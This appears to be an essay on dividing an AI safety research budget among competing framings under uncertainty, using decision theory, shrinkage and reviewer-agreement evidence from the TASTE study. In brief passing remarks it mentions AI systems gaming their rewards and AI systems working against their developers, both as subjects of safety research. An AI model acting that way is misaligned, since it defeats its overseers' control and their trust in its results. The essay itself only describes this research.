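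Disagreements about method are harder to put into credences. Open Philanthropy noted in 2018 that some people reject explicit calculations about speculative matters, and that it would be unfair to judge their position with one. Alignment has a similar dispute, in which theorists doubt that measurable results are much evidence about stronger systems. A funder who sets credences by looking at which agendas have produced such results has therefore rejected the theorists' position before examining their case.

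Still, rival worldviews rarely conflict on every question. A reader of *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, a post about combining conflicting outlooks, pointed to recent debates with researchers from Soares's institute, in which people often had a model that strongly predicted one thing and predicted nothing about another. The reader concluded that people can usually combine worldviews, since on most questions at most one of them implies a strong claim. A funder could trust experimenters about how today's AI models respond to training and still take Soares seriously about what happens when a system becomes far more capable. They would then disagree only about whether evidence from today's models predicts what happens in far more capable ones, and a credence on that question is easier to defend than a credence on a whole school of thought.

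The argument from values is strongest where framings differ over whom AI should serve. Suppose framing C treats that question as the hard part. People who hold C may regard an AI that perfectly obeys a small group of owners as a disaster, while people who hold A may count it as a success, so the two groups no longer agree on what the 1 stands for.

A funder who wants to calculate anyway has to choose an exchange rate between success under different worldviews, and the split depends almost entirely on that choice. If success under C is worth ten times as much as success under A or B, the best split of the $30 million gives C $28.9 million and A the other $1.1 million. If success under A is worth ten times as much as success under B or C, A gets everything. The credences are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in both cases, and no experiment could show which exchange rate is right. Fixed shares at least keep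 the budget from depending on an arbitrary exchange rate.

So a funder might use both methods, setting aside one share of the budget for each account of a good outcome, then using expected value to divide each share among the technical framings that serve it. Most of the disagreement between Soares and OpenMind would then be about how to divide a single share.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has proposed redrawing Open Philanthropy's buckets because he doubted that uncertainty about whether to favour our own species, or only people alive now, was deep enough to justify the old divisions. He suggested buckets for reducing suffering, for reliably building up the world's capacities and for long shots with very large payoffs. People's preferences among these would depend on how far they trust explicit estimates of speculative projects and how much good they think a healthier population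 does later. One critic objected that a bucket for building capacity would favour the people most able to contribute and might abandon the extreme poor. Chappell replied that helping poor people costs so much less that it could still be the better option.

An alignment funder who followed his approach would not give interpretability, debate and assistance games a bucket each. Those are agendas, and people can support any of them for quite different reasons. The funder would look for the disagreements that calculation cannot settle, such as whether evidence from today's models counts. (The shares also depend on how finely the funder divides the list.)

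Chappell thinks diversification is useful beyond disputes about values. In *The train to crazy town* (2026), he suggests that putting everything into the option with the best expected outcome may suit ideal agents but is too risky for the rest of us.

### What fixed buckets leave undone

Fixed shares can waste money even by the standards of the worldviews they are supposed to protect. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere considers a foundation that gives each cause a fixed amount every year. Its grants imply roughly how much it values one cause relative to another. In his example, one year's grants imply that a unit of good in the first cause is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units in the second. The next year, opportunities improve in one cause and worsen in the other, and the same budgets imply a range that conflicts with the first.

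Suppose B has few good proposals this year and C has many. Moving $1 million from B to C would lower the chance of success by 1 percentage point if B is right and raise it by 3 points if C is right. Next year the positions are reversed. If B's manager lends the million to C's manager and gets it back a year later, the chance of success rises by 2 points whichever framing is right. The loan is therefore a good idea regardless of how B and C compare in value, but a foundation with rigid annual budgets won't make it.

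The obvious reply is to allow trades between the buckets. Open Philanthropy had already suggested a deal that would give the long-term bucket more money if the risk of civilisation's collapse turned out to be high, and less if it turned out to be low. An alignment funder could make a similar deal before a new generation of models arrives, giving more money to Soares's framing if good behaviour fails to carry over.

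Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give the most developed account of such trades. They imagine each moral theory as an agent who owns a share of the money equal to the decision maker's credence in that theory. The agents may spend their shares separately or make any deal that benefits them all. If several deals qualify, the agents choose the one with the largest product of gains, measured from what would happen without a deal. Gains of 4 and 4, with a product of 16, therefore beat gains of 2 and 6, with a product of 12. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten makes every product ten times larger and leaves the choice unchanged, so the method needs no exchange rate between theories.

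Their example is a donor torn between a theory on which more births are better and one on which fewer are better. If the donor splits the money equally, half pays for fertility treatment, half pays for contraception, and the effects cancel. Spending everything on malaria nets would be better according to both theories. Two alignment buckets could cancel each other in the same way if one funded faster experiments on very capable models and the other funded efforts to stop them.

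Trades also let managers jointly fund projects that each would reject alone. Suppose a $1 million project would add 2 percentage points to the chance of success whichever of A or B is right. With $15 million for A and $9 million for B, the last million in each bucket adds about 2.4 points if A is right and 3.2 if B is right, so neither manager would fund the project alone. Weighted by the funder's credences in A and B, the project adds 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6 points overall, while the last million in either bucket adds at most 1.2. If the managers split the cost equally, A's manager gives up 1.2 points to gain 2, and B's gives up 1.6 to gain 2.

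Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, makes a broader version of this complaint. It objects to setting each cause's budget before looking for good projects, because money funds particular projects, which differ greatly within a cause. In 2026 it launched a fund that compares giving opportunities across causes under 14 worldviews, with an explicit credence in each. The worldviews still influence where the money goes, but no cause has a fixed share.

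Sempere regards trading as a stopgap, because the negotiated exchange rate depends on who bargains well and who is stubborn. He suspects that a funder would usually do better to decide directly how much each kind of good is worth. He admits that nobody can yet make good estimates for the most speculative causes, but he thinks better ones would cost a foundation of Open Philanthropy's size less than $10 million. For alignment framings that share a goal, his advice amounts to the risk-neutral method. It is much less helpful for the dispute over whom AI should serve, because better estimates may not produce an exchange rate that both sides accept.

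Stable budgets also have a practical advantage, because a field's organisations would struggle to keep going if its funding went from $100 million to $20 million and then to $300 million. In response, Sempere suggested rebalancing every few years, which would capture some of the gains from trade without forcing a laboratory to fire its staff after one bad year.

### Shares in proportion to credence

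The simplest buckets give each framing a share of the budget equal to the funder's credence in it. In the three-framing example, A gets $15 million, B gets $9 million and C gets $6 million. The overall chance of success is

0.5 × 0.528 + 0.3 × 0.362 + 0.2 × 0.259 = 0.424

| Plan for $30m | To A | To B | To C | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | $30m | 0 | 0 | 0.388 |
| Equal shares | $10m | $10m | $10m | 0.393 |
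| Shares equal to credences | $15m | $9m | $6m | 0.424 |
| Best split | $19.5m | $9.3m | $1.2m | 0.435 |

Proportional shares fall about one percentage point short of the best split. Dividing the money optimally could reach 0.424 with $28.9 million, so proportional shares waste about $1.1 million. The loss comes mainly from C, which gets $4.8 million more than under the best split. Equal shares do much worse and barely beat putting everything on A.

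Kaczmarek and colleagues warn that expected value supports proportional shares only by coincidence, or when returns diminish at exactly the right rate. Returns on Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic curve diminish at that rate, so a funder who believed in the curve could choose proportional shares without any theory of worldviews. If returns don't diminish at all, maximizing expected value means giving the whole budget to one place. In one of their examples, a donor has 60% credence in a theory that rates deworming five times as highly as soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory that reverses the ratings. Maximizing expected value would send the whole donation to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer a 60–40 split, but they defend it as a fair compromise between moral theories, which is a weaker reason when the disagreement is about how neural networks behave.

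Tadepalli offers a defence that does not depend on values. He simulated a cautious donor who is unsure how much good each of two causes does, and compared several simple rules with the donor's best possible split. Giving in proportion to the best guess about each cause's value was rarely the best rule, but it was never extremely wrong, and on average it came closest to the ideal. This rule sets shares by estimated value rather than credence, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the example. A funder who has little trust in their returns curves might still want a rule that avoids extreme errors.

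How far the rule falls short of the best split depends on the size of the budget. At $100 million, proportional shares give a 0.818 chance of success, about half a percentage point below the best split. At $10 million, the best plan is to back A alone, and proportional shares reduce the chance of success by about an eighth compared with that plan. Karnofsky did not think worldview diversification made sense for someone giving $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest. Coefficient Giving likewise says that smaller donors, and donors with more conviction, can reasonably focus on a single area.

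## Choose a split that holds up under every credible framing

Small changes in a funder's credences can move a lot of money. With credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best split of the $30 million gives C $1.2 million, but with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 it gives C $8.1 million. Few people could explain why their credence in C is 0.2 and not 0.3. Some philosophers and economists conclude that such numbers are too arbitrary to base an optimal split on, and that a funder should choose a split that does tolerably well under every framing the funder takes seriously.

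In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines asking a friend for the chance of rain tomorrow and hearing "0.50496847". Most people would find this answer silly. Clifton thinks anyone who does has already accepted imprecise beliefs and only has to decide how imprecise to be in a given case.

*Should you go with your best guess?* applies this idea to campaigning for a pause in AI development. A pause might give safety researchers and governments time to prepare, but it might also come while models are still too unlike the dangerous ones, or restrain only the careful developers. Someone who has weighed these possibilities may be unable to say whether a pause is more likely to help, more likely to do harm, or equally likely to do either. Nearly 34,000 people signed an open letter for a pause. If that number rose to 40,000, someone whose credences were exactly balanced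 should start to favour the pause, but someone who could not compare the two sides might reasonably stay undecided.

The post represents such a person's beliefs as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. According to the post, the edges of the set are also arbitrary, but less so than a single number. Elga (2010) disagrees in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, using an argument about bets offered over time to conclude that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. Even if he is right, his conclusion does not determine what a foundation's credence in C should be.

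### Ellsberg's urn

Economists use the term "ambiguity" for uncertainty this deep. The standard illustration comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball.

Most people would rather win $100 if the ball is red than if it is black. Most would also rather win $100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. No credences can justify both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than black. The second implies that black is more likely than red, because yellow wins under both options.

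People prefer the bets with known odds, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90. This preference is called ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg tried his examples on leading decision theorists, and some of them, including Leonard Savage, kept to their choices after thinking them over, even though those choices violate Savage's own axioms. Ellsberg thought that such people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies, without actually expecting it.

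Ambiguity aversion can greatly change the best split of the $30 million, unlike the risk aversion discussed earlier, which applies even when the odds are known and left the best split unchanged.

### Four rules

Let P be the set of credences a funder considers reasonable, and let p be any member of P. E_p[u] is the expected value of a plan under p. In the three-framing example, this is the plan's overall chance of success.

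The best-known rule is maxmin expected utility. It selects the plan with the highest value of

min over p in P of E_p[u]

so it judges each plan by the credences least favourable to it. In Ellsberg's urn, the worst-case chance of winning is zero for black and one in three for red. It is one in three for red or yellow and two in three for black or yellow. Maxmin therefore reproduces the choices that most people make.

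Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from a set of axioms in 1989. Under one of these axioms, a mixture of two gambles that a person likes equally is at least as good as either. For example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a worst-case chance of zero, but tossing a coin to decide between them gives one chance in three, whatever the mix of black and yellow in the urn. Dean and Ortoleva (2012), in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, treat an axiom of this kind as a preference for hedging.

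Leonid Hurwicz, an economist, proposed a less gloomy rule in 1951. It ranks plans by a mixture of their best and worst cases,

α × max over p in P of E_p[u] + (1 − α) × min over p in P of E_p[u]

where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures optimism. At α = 0 this is maxmin.

Both rules ignore everything between the extremes. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, take the middle into account. Their decision maker gives each member of P a weight, μ, and picks the plan with the highest value of

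E_μ[φ(E_p[u])]

To use this model, a funder works out a plan's expected value under each p, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages the outputs using the weights. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected value. If φ flattens as it rises, as a square root does, bad results count for more. The model separates what the funder believes from how much they dislike ambiguity. But it requires weights, so it is little help to a funder who thinks any weights would be arbitrary.

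Savage's minimax regret needs no weights. A plan's regret under a framing is the difference between the best result any plan could achieve if that framing is right and the result this plan achieves. The rule selects the plan with the smallest value of

max over framings of (best possible result − this plan's result)

### Ten million dollars each

A funder with no credences has to include every possible set of credences in P, even those that assign probability 1 to A, B or C. A plan's worst case is then that the framing with the least money is right. The funder gets the best worst case by giving each framing $10 million, which yields a 1 − e^(−10/20) = 0.393 chance of success whichever framing is right.

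Minimax regret gives the same answer. A funder who knew the right framing would spend all $30 million on it and have a 0.777 chance of success, so a plan's regret is 0.777 minus its own chance of success.

| Plan for $30m | Regret if A is right | Regret if B is right | Regret if C is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 0 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.777 |
| Best split under the stated credences | 0.154 | 0.405 | 0.719 | 0.719 |
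| Shares equal to credences | 0.249 | 0.414 | 0.518 | 0.518 |
| Equal shares | 0.383 | 0.383 | 0.383 | 0.383 |

If the stated credences are sound, equal shares lower the funder's overall chance of success by about four percentage points compared with the best split. The chance of success rises from 6% to 39% if C is right and falls from 62% to 39% if A is right.

A funder gives up less by hedging this way when returns diminish. Rolling a die to choose one framing and giving it all the money would also produce the same chance of success under every framing, but that chance would be only 0.259.

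*Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* reaches a similar conclusion from a result in finance. As investors become more unsure about all their options, the best portfolio approaches equal shares. The post suggests that donors who are deeply and similarly unsure about several charities should divide their money roughly evenly. When a reader asked why this would beat picking one option at random, the author replied that the result might depend on risk aversion. The three-framing example doesn't need to assume risk aversion, because its returns diminish.

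Most funders, however, know something about the credences. If a funder is confident only that each credence is within 0.1 of the stated figure, the maxmin split is $13.8 million for A and $8.1 million each for B and C. This plan has at least a 0.399 chance of success under any credences in that range, while the original best split could fall to 0.378. If the stated credences are correct, the maxmin plan lowers the chance of success by just under two percentage points. That seems a reasonable sacrifice, though the plan also improves the worst case by only about two points.

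Without credences, Hurwicz's rule recommends equal shares when α is at most one third. At α = 0.5, it puts $19.2 million on one framing and $5.4 million on each of the others, but it doesn't determine which framing gets the larger amount.

In the smooth model, the funder can treat certainty in each framing as a separate p and use the stated credences as weights. With a square root for φ, the split is $15.5 million, $9.1 million and $5.4 million, which is very close to dividing the money in proportion to the credences. The split moves because φ applies to the chance of success under each framing before the funder averages them, whereas risk aversion applies only to the overall chance.

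### Dividing the money when returns are constant

A funder who minimises regret may have a reason to divide the money even if the last dollar does as much good as the first. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, illustrates this with an imaginary disease, x-pox. Everyone in a community will catch it, and anyone left untreated will die. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment will save everybody or nobody, but if it gives each treatment to half the community, it will certainly save half.

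If the treatments are equally likely to work, the expected number of survivors is the same however the agency divides the community between them. But the largest possible regret is the whole community if the agency uses one treatment, and half the community if it uses both equally.

Manski also has a formula for choosing between a familiar treatment, which produces a known welfare W, and a new one, which could produce anything from L to U. If a fraction d of people get the new treatment, the largest regret is (1 − d) × (U − W) if the new treatment is better and d × (W − L) if the old one is. These are equal when

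d = (U − W) / (U − L)

which gives some people each treatment whenever it is unclear which is better.

In one of his examples, pupils complete an average of 2.7 of the four grades of high school under the existing curriculum. Under a new one, the average could be anything from 0 to 4. The formula assigns (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5%, of pupils to the new curriculum. Each year's results narrow the range, and the share rises to 40%, 50% and 70%. After four years, the school district knows that pupils complete an average of 3.1 grades under the new curriculum and assigns everyone to it.

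An alignment funder could update their split in the same way only if early results show which framing is right, and OpenMind's early results did not.

The x-pox case also differs from alignment because a community can save half its members. Manski notes that a single patient cannot diversify, because each person gets one treatment and either lives or dies. He also warns that a policy may be impossible to divide when it affects everybody, as with carbon emissions. With constant returns, an alignment funder is in much the same position as the patient. Dividing the budget gives a middling chance of complete success under either framing, rather than saving half the world. Whether that is better than an equal gamble on one framing depends on how much the funder dislikes ambiguity for its own sake.

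According to *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008), the minimax-regret criterion always divides people between two policies when it is unclear which is better, unless there are large fixed costs or moral objections to treating people differently. Fixed costs matter for alignment because an equal split may leave an agenda with less than it needs to start.

### Refusing free information

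Ambiguity-averse funders can make plans they will later want to break. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) show this in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* with a version of Ellsberg's urn. In a grant version of the example, a maxmin funder is sure that A has a one in three chance of being right but has no idea how the other two thirds divide between B and C. The first of two projects will succeed if B or C is right, and the second if A or C is right. The first has a two in three chance of success, but the second might have only a one in three chance, so the funder prefers the first.

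Suppose a free experiment then shows that C is wrong. The first project will now succeed only if B is right, which has a worst-case chance of zero. The second will succeed only if A is right, which has a worst-case chance of one in three, so the funder switches to the second project. If the experiment had shown that C was right, both projects would have succeeded. Waiting for the result therefore amounts to choosing the second project, which the funder originally liked less. A funder who foresees this would rather fund the first project immediately, without seeing the result.

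The funder could instead promise to follow the original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that money already spent can then affect later choices. In their example, a person can first pay $3 to win $10 if a ball drawn from an urn is yellow. They then learn that it is not yellow and must bet on one of the two remaining colours. The bets on offer are the same either way, but someone following the best original plan will choose one colour if they paid and the other if they did not. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think most economists would consider this irrational. Their criticism covers maxmin and the smooth model, but explicitly not minimax regret.

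Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, answers that people who dislike ambiguity cannot have complete freedom in their attitude to it, decide only on the basis of what can still happen, and also always carry out their original plans. He thinks it can be rational to give up the last of these. On his account, the funder who ignores the experiment still values information, but values commitment more. If the funder could read the results and remain bound to the first project, they would have no reason to ignore the experiment.

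A foundation can often bind itself in this way, for example by signing a five-year grant before the results arrive. But it would then lose some of the freedom to change course that Karnofsky valued in backing several causes. This is a serious drawback in a field where people run experiments largely to find out which framing is right.

### When the worst case takes over

The equal split looks moderate partly because the example gives all three framings the same returns curve. Suppose progress on C costs five times as much, so that spending c million dollars gives a 1 − e^(−c/100) chance of success if C is right. To equalize the chances of success, maxmin now gives C $21.4 million, even though money does the least good there, and gives A and B $4.3 million each. The guaranteed chance of success falls to 0.193.

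Minimax regret does nearly the opposite, giving C about $0.5 million and splitting the rest equally between A and B. Even the whole $30 million would give only a 26% chance of success if C is right, so a funder who neglects C has little to regret.

A framing under which no research can succeed would be an even bigger problem for maxmin. If a funder with no credences adds one to the list, every plan has a worst case of zero, so maxmin ranks all plans equally. Adding the framing doesn't change the ranking under minimax regret, because no plan could have done better if that framing were right.

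A defender of maxmin can reply that the funder should leave extreme credences out of P. The range of 0.1 either side of the stated figures, for example, gave a sensible split. The people Ellsberg described were only somewhat more pessimistic than their best estimates, which also suggests a narrow range or a smooth rule. But to narrow the range, the funder must make some of the probability judgements that the rule was supposed to avoid.

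### Who draws up the list

Suppose someone persuades the funder that B is really two framings, and that money spent on either will be useless if the other is right. An equal split then gives each of the four framings $7.5 million. B's combined share rises from a third to a half, and the guaranteed chance of success falls from 0.393 to 0.313.

If a risk-neutral funder divided their 0.3 credence equally between the two new framings, their best split would give A $24.1 million, C $5.8 million and the two parts of B less than $0.1 million together, down from $9.3 million for B before the division. The same argument about B would lead the other funder to give it half the budget.

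If the two versions of B differ only in name, splitting B should not matter. The same grants help under both, so they have the same worst case, and maxmin still needs only $10 million to cover them. A funder who divides the money by the number of names would get this wrong. It is therefore safer to count framings as separate only when they call for different grants. Applying that test requires someone who understands both framings well enough to predict which work would be useful under each, and advocates have an incentive to present their own version as distinct.

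The funder also needs a standard for which framings are credible enough to list. A framing in which the funder has 1% credence gets nothing if it is left off the list and $7.5 million if it joins A, B and C. Excluding it means deciding that 1% is too low, so even a funder who distrusts exact credences needs rough ones. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* counts keeping the money as one of a donor's options and uses this to argue against paralysis, since an even split would leave only a small part unspent. In the three-framing example, that part would be $7.5 million. But the funder knows that unspent money achieves nothing there, so there is no reason to give it an equal share.

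A foundation's staff would probably write the list of framings, and they are likely to draw finer distinctions among the ones they know best. Outside specialists could correct some of this, although they would have their own favourites. Whatever rule the foundation uses to split its money, it won't fund a framing that nobody involved has thought of.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether an alignment funder uses any of these rules. Neither Coefficient Giving's aim of equal marginal returns nor the informal judgement that 80,000 Hours describes is maxmin or minimax regret. An even spread of grants would not be good evidence that a funder uses one of these rules, because a risk-neutral funder with a large enough budget would also divide it fairly evenly.

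## Diversify because funders misjudge research

A funder can state credences and still suspect they are wrong. Suppose the funder in the three-framing example has the order backwards, and someone with better judgement would give A 0.2, B 0.3 and C 0.5. The funder doesn't know this and spends the $30 million according to the original figures.

| Plan for $30m | Chance of success if the funder's credences are sound | Chance of success if they are reversed |
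|---|---|---|
| All on A | 0.388 | 0.155 |
| Best split under the funder's credences | 0.435 | 0.265 |
| Shares equal to the funder's credences | 0.424 | 0.344 |
| Equal shares | 0.393 | 0.393 |

The supposedly best split beats equal shares by about four percentage points when the funder's credences are sound, but loses to them by almost 13 when the credences are reversed. Minimax regret also leads to equal shares, but for a funder who has no credences. This funder has credences and wants protection in case they are wrong. Setting shares equal to the credences sacrifices less than equal shares do if the funder is right. It does one point worse than the supposedly best split in that case, and eight points better if the funder has the order backwards.

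Diversifying to guard against funders' errors is worthwhile only if those errors are likely as well as serious. There is a statistical reason to expect that a funder's favourite will often turn out worse than it looked.

### The optimizer's curse

A hypothetical funder is choosing among three agendas that would each add exactly 20 percentage points to the chance of success. The funder's estimates of their value are unbiased, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the funder picks the agenda with the highest estimate, that estimate will average 24.2 points. With ten agendas to choose from, it will average 27.7. The winning estimate is too high on average because the funder is more likely to pick an agenda after overestimating it.

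The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. It gets worse with more options and vaguer estimates, and a funder comparing dozens of speculative agendas has both problems.

The remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose the true values of grants have mean m and variance τ², and that a funder's estimate y of one grant contains an error with variance σ². If both distributions are normal, the best guess at the grant's true value is

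m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (y − m)

The fraction in brackets is close to 1 when estimates are precise and close to 0 when they are mostly noise. Suppose $1 million grants add 1 percentage point to the chance of success on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A funder estimates that an unusual theoretical project would add 3 points, with a typical error of 1 point. The fraction is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so the best guess is 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4 points. The funder estimates that a second project would add only 2.4 points, but knows this kind of work well, so the typical error is 0.5. The fraction is then 0.5 and the best guess is 1.7 points, which makes the second project the better grant.

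Shrinkage can therefore count against unfamiliar framings, because funders estimate those least precisely. If every estimate is equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change the order, and a small donor would still give everything to the same favourite. With a larger budget and diminishing returns, the amounts do change. Moving the three credences halfway towards one third makes them about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.27, and the best split then gives C $5.9 million instead of $1.2 million.

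### A funder who knows this should already have flatter credences

The main objection to the insurance argument, already present in that last calculation, is that a funder who worries about being wrong can adjust their credences to reflect that doubt and then maximise expected value as before.

Suppose the funder sees a one-in-four chance that the order is backwards. Weighting the two sets of figures accordingly gives credences of 0.425 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.275 for C. Under these credences, the original split has a 0.392 chance of success and equal shares have a 0.393 chance. The best split, $15.2 million for A, $8.3 million for B and $6.5 million for C, has a 0.404 chance. Once the funder has corrected its credences, spreading the money more evenly than this lowers the chance of success.

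So diversification insures only against overconfidence that the funder has not already corrected. This objection is sound in principle, and it means that funders should not count the argument twice, once in their credences and again in how they split the money. How much it weakens the argument in practice depends on how well funders correct themselves. Using the formula requires estimates of τ² and σ², and a foundation that makes most decisions by conversation and gut feeling has probably estimated neither.

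A crude spending rule may help a foundation that never corrects its credences. If the board forbids staff to spend more than half the budget on one framing, their best allocation is $15 million to A, $11.6 million to B and $3.4 million to C. The rule lowers the chance of success by less than one percentage point if the original credences are sound and raises it by five points if they are reversed. It therefore raises the overall chance of success if the probability of a reversal is above about 13%.

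The calculations above shrank the funder's credences towards equal ones, which suits a funder with no other information. A modest funder might instead move towards the average view of informed researchers, which can lead it to hedge less. Suppose those researchers give A 0.7, B 0.2 and C 0.1. If the funder moves halfway towards their view, its credences become 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, and the best split becomes $23.75 million for A, $6.25 million for B and nothing for C.

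### How far people agree about safety proposals

The size of the correction depends on how noisy judgements of research are. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on this in AI safety. Its aim was to find out whether AI models could evaluate safety proposals, which required first checking whether people could.

The study started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for four-month projects. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, worked out questions that might have motivated these projects and wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each set of three proposals, scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

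Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Only judgements that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly confident about did clearly better than chance, at 68%, and these made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

An agreement rate can be turned into a shrinkage fraction. If two judges make independent errors of equal size, the correlation between their scores equals τ² / (τ² + σ²), the fraction in the formula. When scores are roughly normal, an agreement rate g implies a correlation of

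sin(π × (g − 0.5))

with the angle in radians. Agreement of 53% implies a correlation of about 0.09, and agreement of 68% implies about 0.54. A funder relying on one ordinary reading of a proposal should therefore discard over nine tenths of its apparent advantage over the average. For a confident judgement that has survived a discussion, the funder should discard a little under half.

These fractions are probably too low for real grantmaking. One model wrote all the proposals, and several rounds of filtering removed the weaker ones, so the researchers were comparing proposals of similar quality. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that they had about ten minutes to read and discuss each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Grantmakers can spend longer and can look at the applicants' earlier work.

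More time would fix only some of the disagreements, however. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. Soares and OpenMind's staff could read each other's proposals for a month and still disagree for these reasons.

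All the original proposals came from three neighbouring areas of experimental work: trying to keep AI systems safe even if they work against their developers, building misaligned models to study them, and looking for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. If experienced people agree this little within such a narrow range, their comparisons of experiments with mathematical theory are unlikely to be more reliable.

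Ordinary science funders also have trouble judging research. In 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, all of which the agency had eventually funded. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer, on average, than scores for two different applications. This result overstates the problem, because agreement can appear to be zero when a study includes only the strongest proposals, as Elena Erosheva and colleagues later showed.

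A 2011 study by Nicholas Graves and colleagues examined all 2,705 proposals in an Australian funding round. They recalculated the results many times, allowing for random variation in panel members' scores. Across these recalculations, 9% of the proposals always won funding, 61% never did, and 29% sometimes did. Reviewers seem able to reject most of what a funder shouldn't support, but they are much worse at ranking what remains.

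High agreement would not prove that a funder's judgement was good, either. Reviewers who trained together may agree because they all overrate the same agenda. The ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre. Agreement measures the noise in their judgements but can't reveal a bias they share, and a shared bias in favour of one framing is the error that would most distort how a funder splits money between framings.

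### The bet on reinforcement learning

The best-known charge that the field misjudged research came from the two researchers who argued for a diverse portfolio in 2022. They said early safety researchers had overcommitted to reinforcement learning. Leaders had encouraged people to work with it because it was the more general method, since almost any learning problem can be described in its terms. Meanwhile, most of machine learning was making faster progress with other kinds of deep learning. The critics added that problems become more expensive to solve the longer researchers neglect them.

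Krakovna's 2017 post *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* gives some support to this account. She took reinforcement learning as the example of how a general AI might work, and expected such a system to game its reward in cleverer ways than existing ones did. But she wanted researchers to cover as many reasonable assumptions as possible. She called the work of Soares's institute somewhat controversial, but valued it because it relied on assumptions that no other group was exploring. She also listed some neglected possibilities, including less popular learning algorithms and systems built from separately trained modules.

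Her list did not include systems that learn mainly by predicting text, which produced the next great advances. A funder who gave a grant to every item on it in 2017 would still have missed these systems. Spreading money protects a funder who has ranked the known options badly, but it protects much less when the best option is missing from the list.

The case against reinforcement learning also looks weaker now than it did in 2022. Training from human feedback began as a reinforcement learning method, and developers later used it on language models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research on pretraining (learning from large quantities of text and other data), reinforcement learning and alignment, so both sides of the old argument were working on something that mattered. Anyone who judged the early bet on reinforcement learning in 2022 would have rated it lower than it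 deserves today, and that judgment may change again.

It is also unclear whether spreading the $9 million or so that donors gave in 2017 would have been the better policy. In the three-framing example, a funder with that budget should put all of it on A, and that decision would still have been correct given what the funder knew, even if A turned out to be wrong. The example's invented curve may not fit 2017, but under any curve a sound decision can turn out badly. To show that the field misjudged its options, the critics would need evidence that people at the time had good reason to expect more from the rest of deep learning. The wider machine learning community's enthusiasm for it was some such evidence. The episode shows that a research field can crowd into one area, but it doesn't show how much harm the crowding did.

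### More judges

If one person's scores are mostly noise, a funder can average several people's. With k evaluators whose errors are independent, and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the shrinkage fraction for the average score is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Starting from 0.09, four evaluators raise the fraction to 0.28 and ten raise it to 0.5. But assigning ten evaluators to each proposal would occupy a sixth or more of the world's AI safety grantmakers. The improvement also depends on the evaluators' errors being independent. Ten people from the same office share many of their mistakes, and averaging doesn't remove the shared ones.

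The results from TASTE suggest that funders could get more useful judgements through two simple habits, asking evaluators how confident they are and asking for scores as well as rankings. Confidence helped identify the useful judgements, at least after discussion, and agreement rose when a researcher had scored two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues selected for confidence and a gap of that size, and limited how often any proposal appeared. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimated that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. The estimate compares scores that different people gave to each proposal. A stricter method, using only people who had read both, gives 83% but covers just 50 of the pairs.

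AI models would be the cheapest extra judges if they were accurate. On those 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' probability estimates by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

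The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers had discussed their scores and the models had not. Without discussion, the researchers did no better than chance either. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it would be more precise to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The test is also small, with a margin of error of about ten points for each model.

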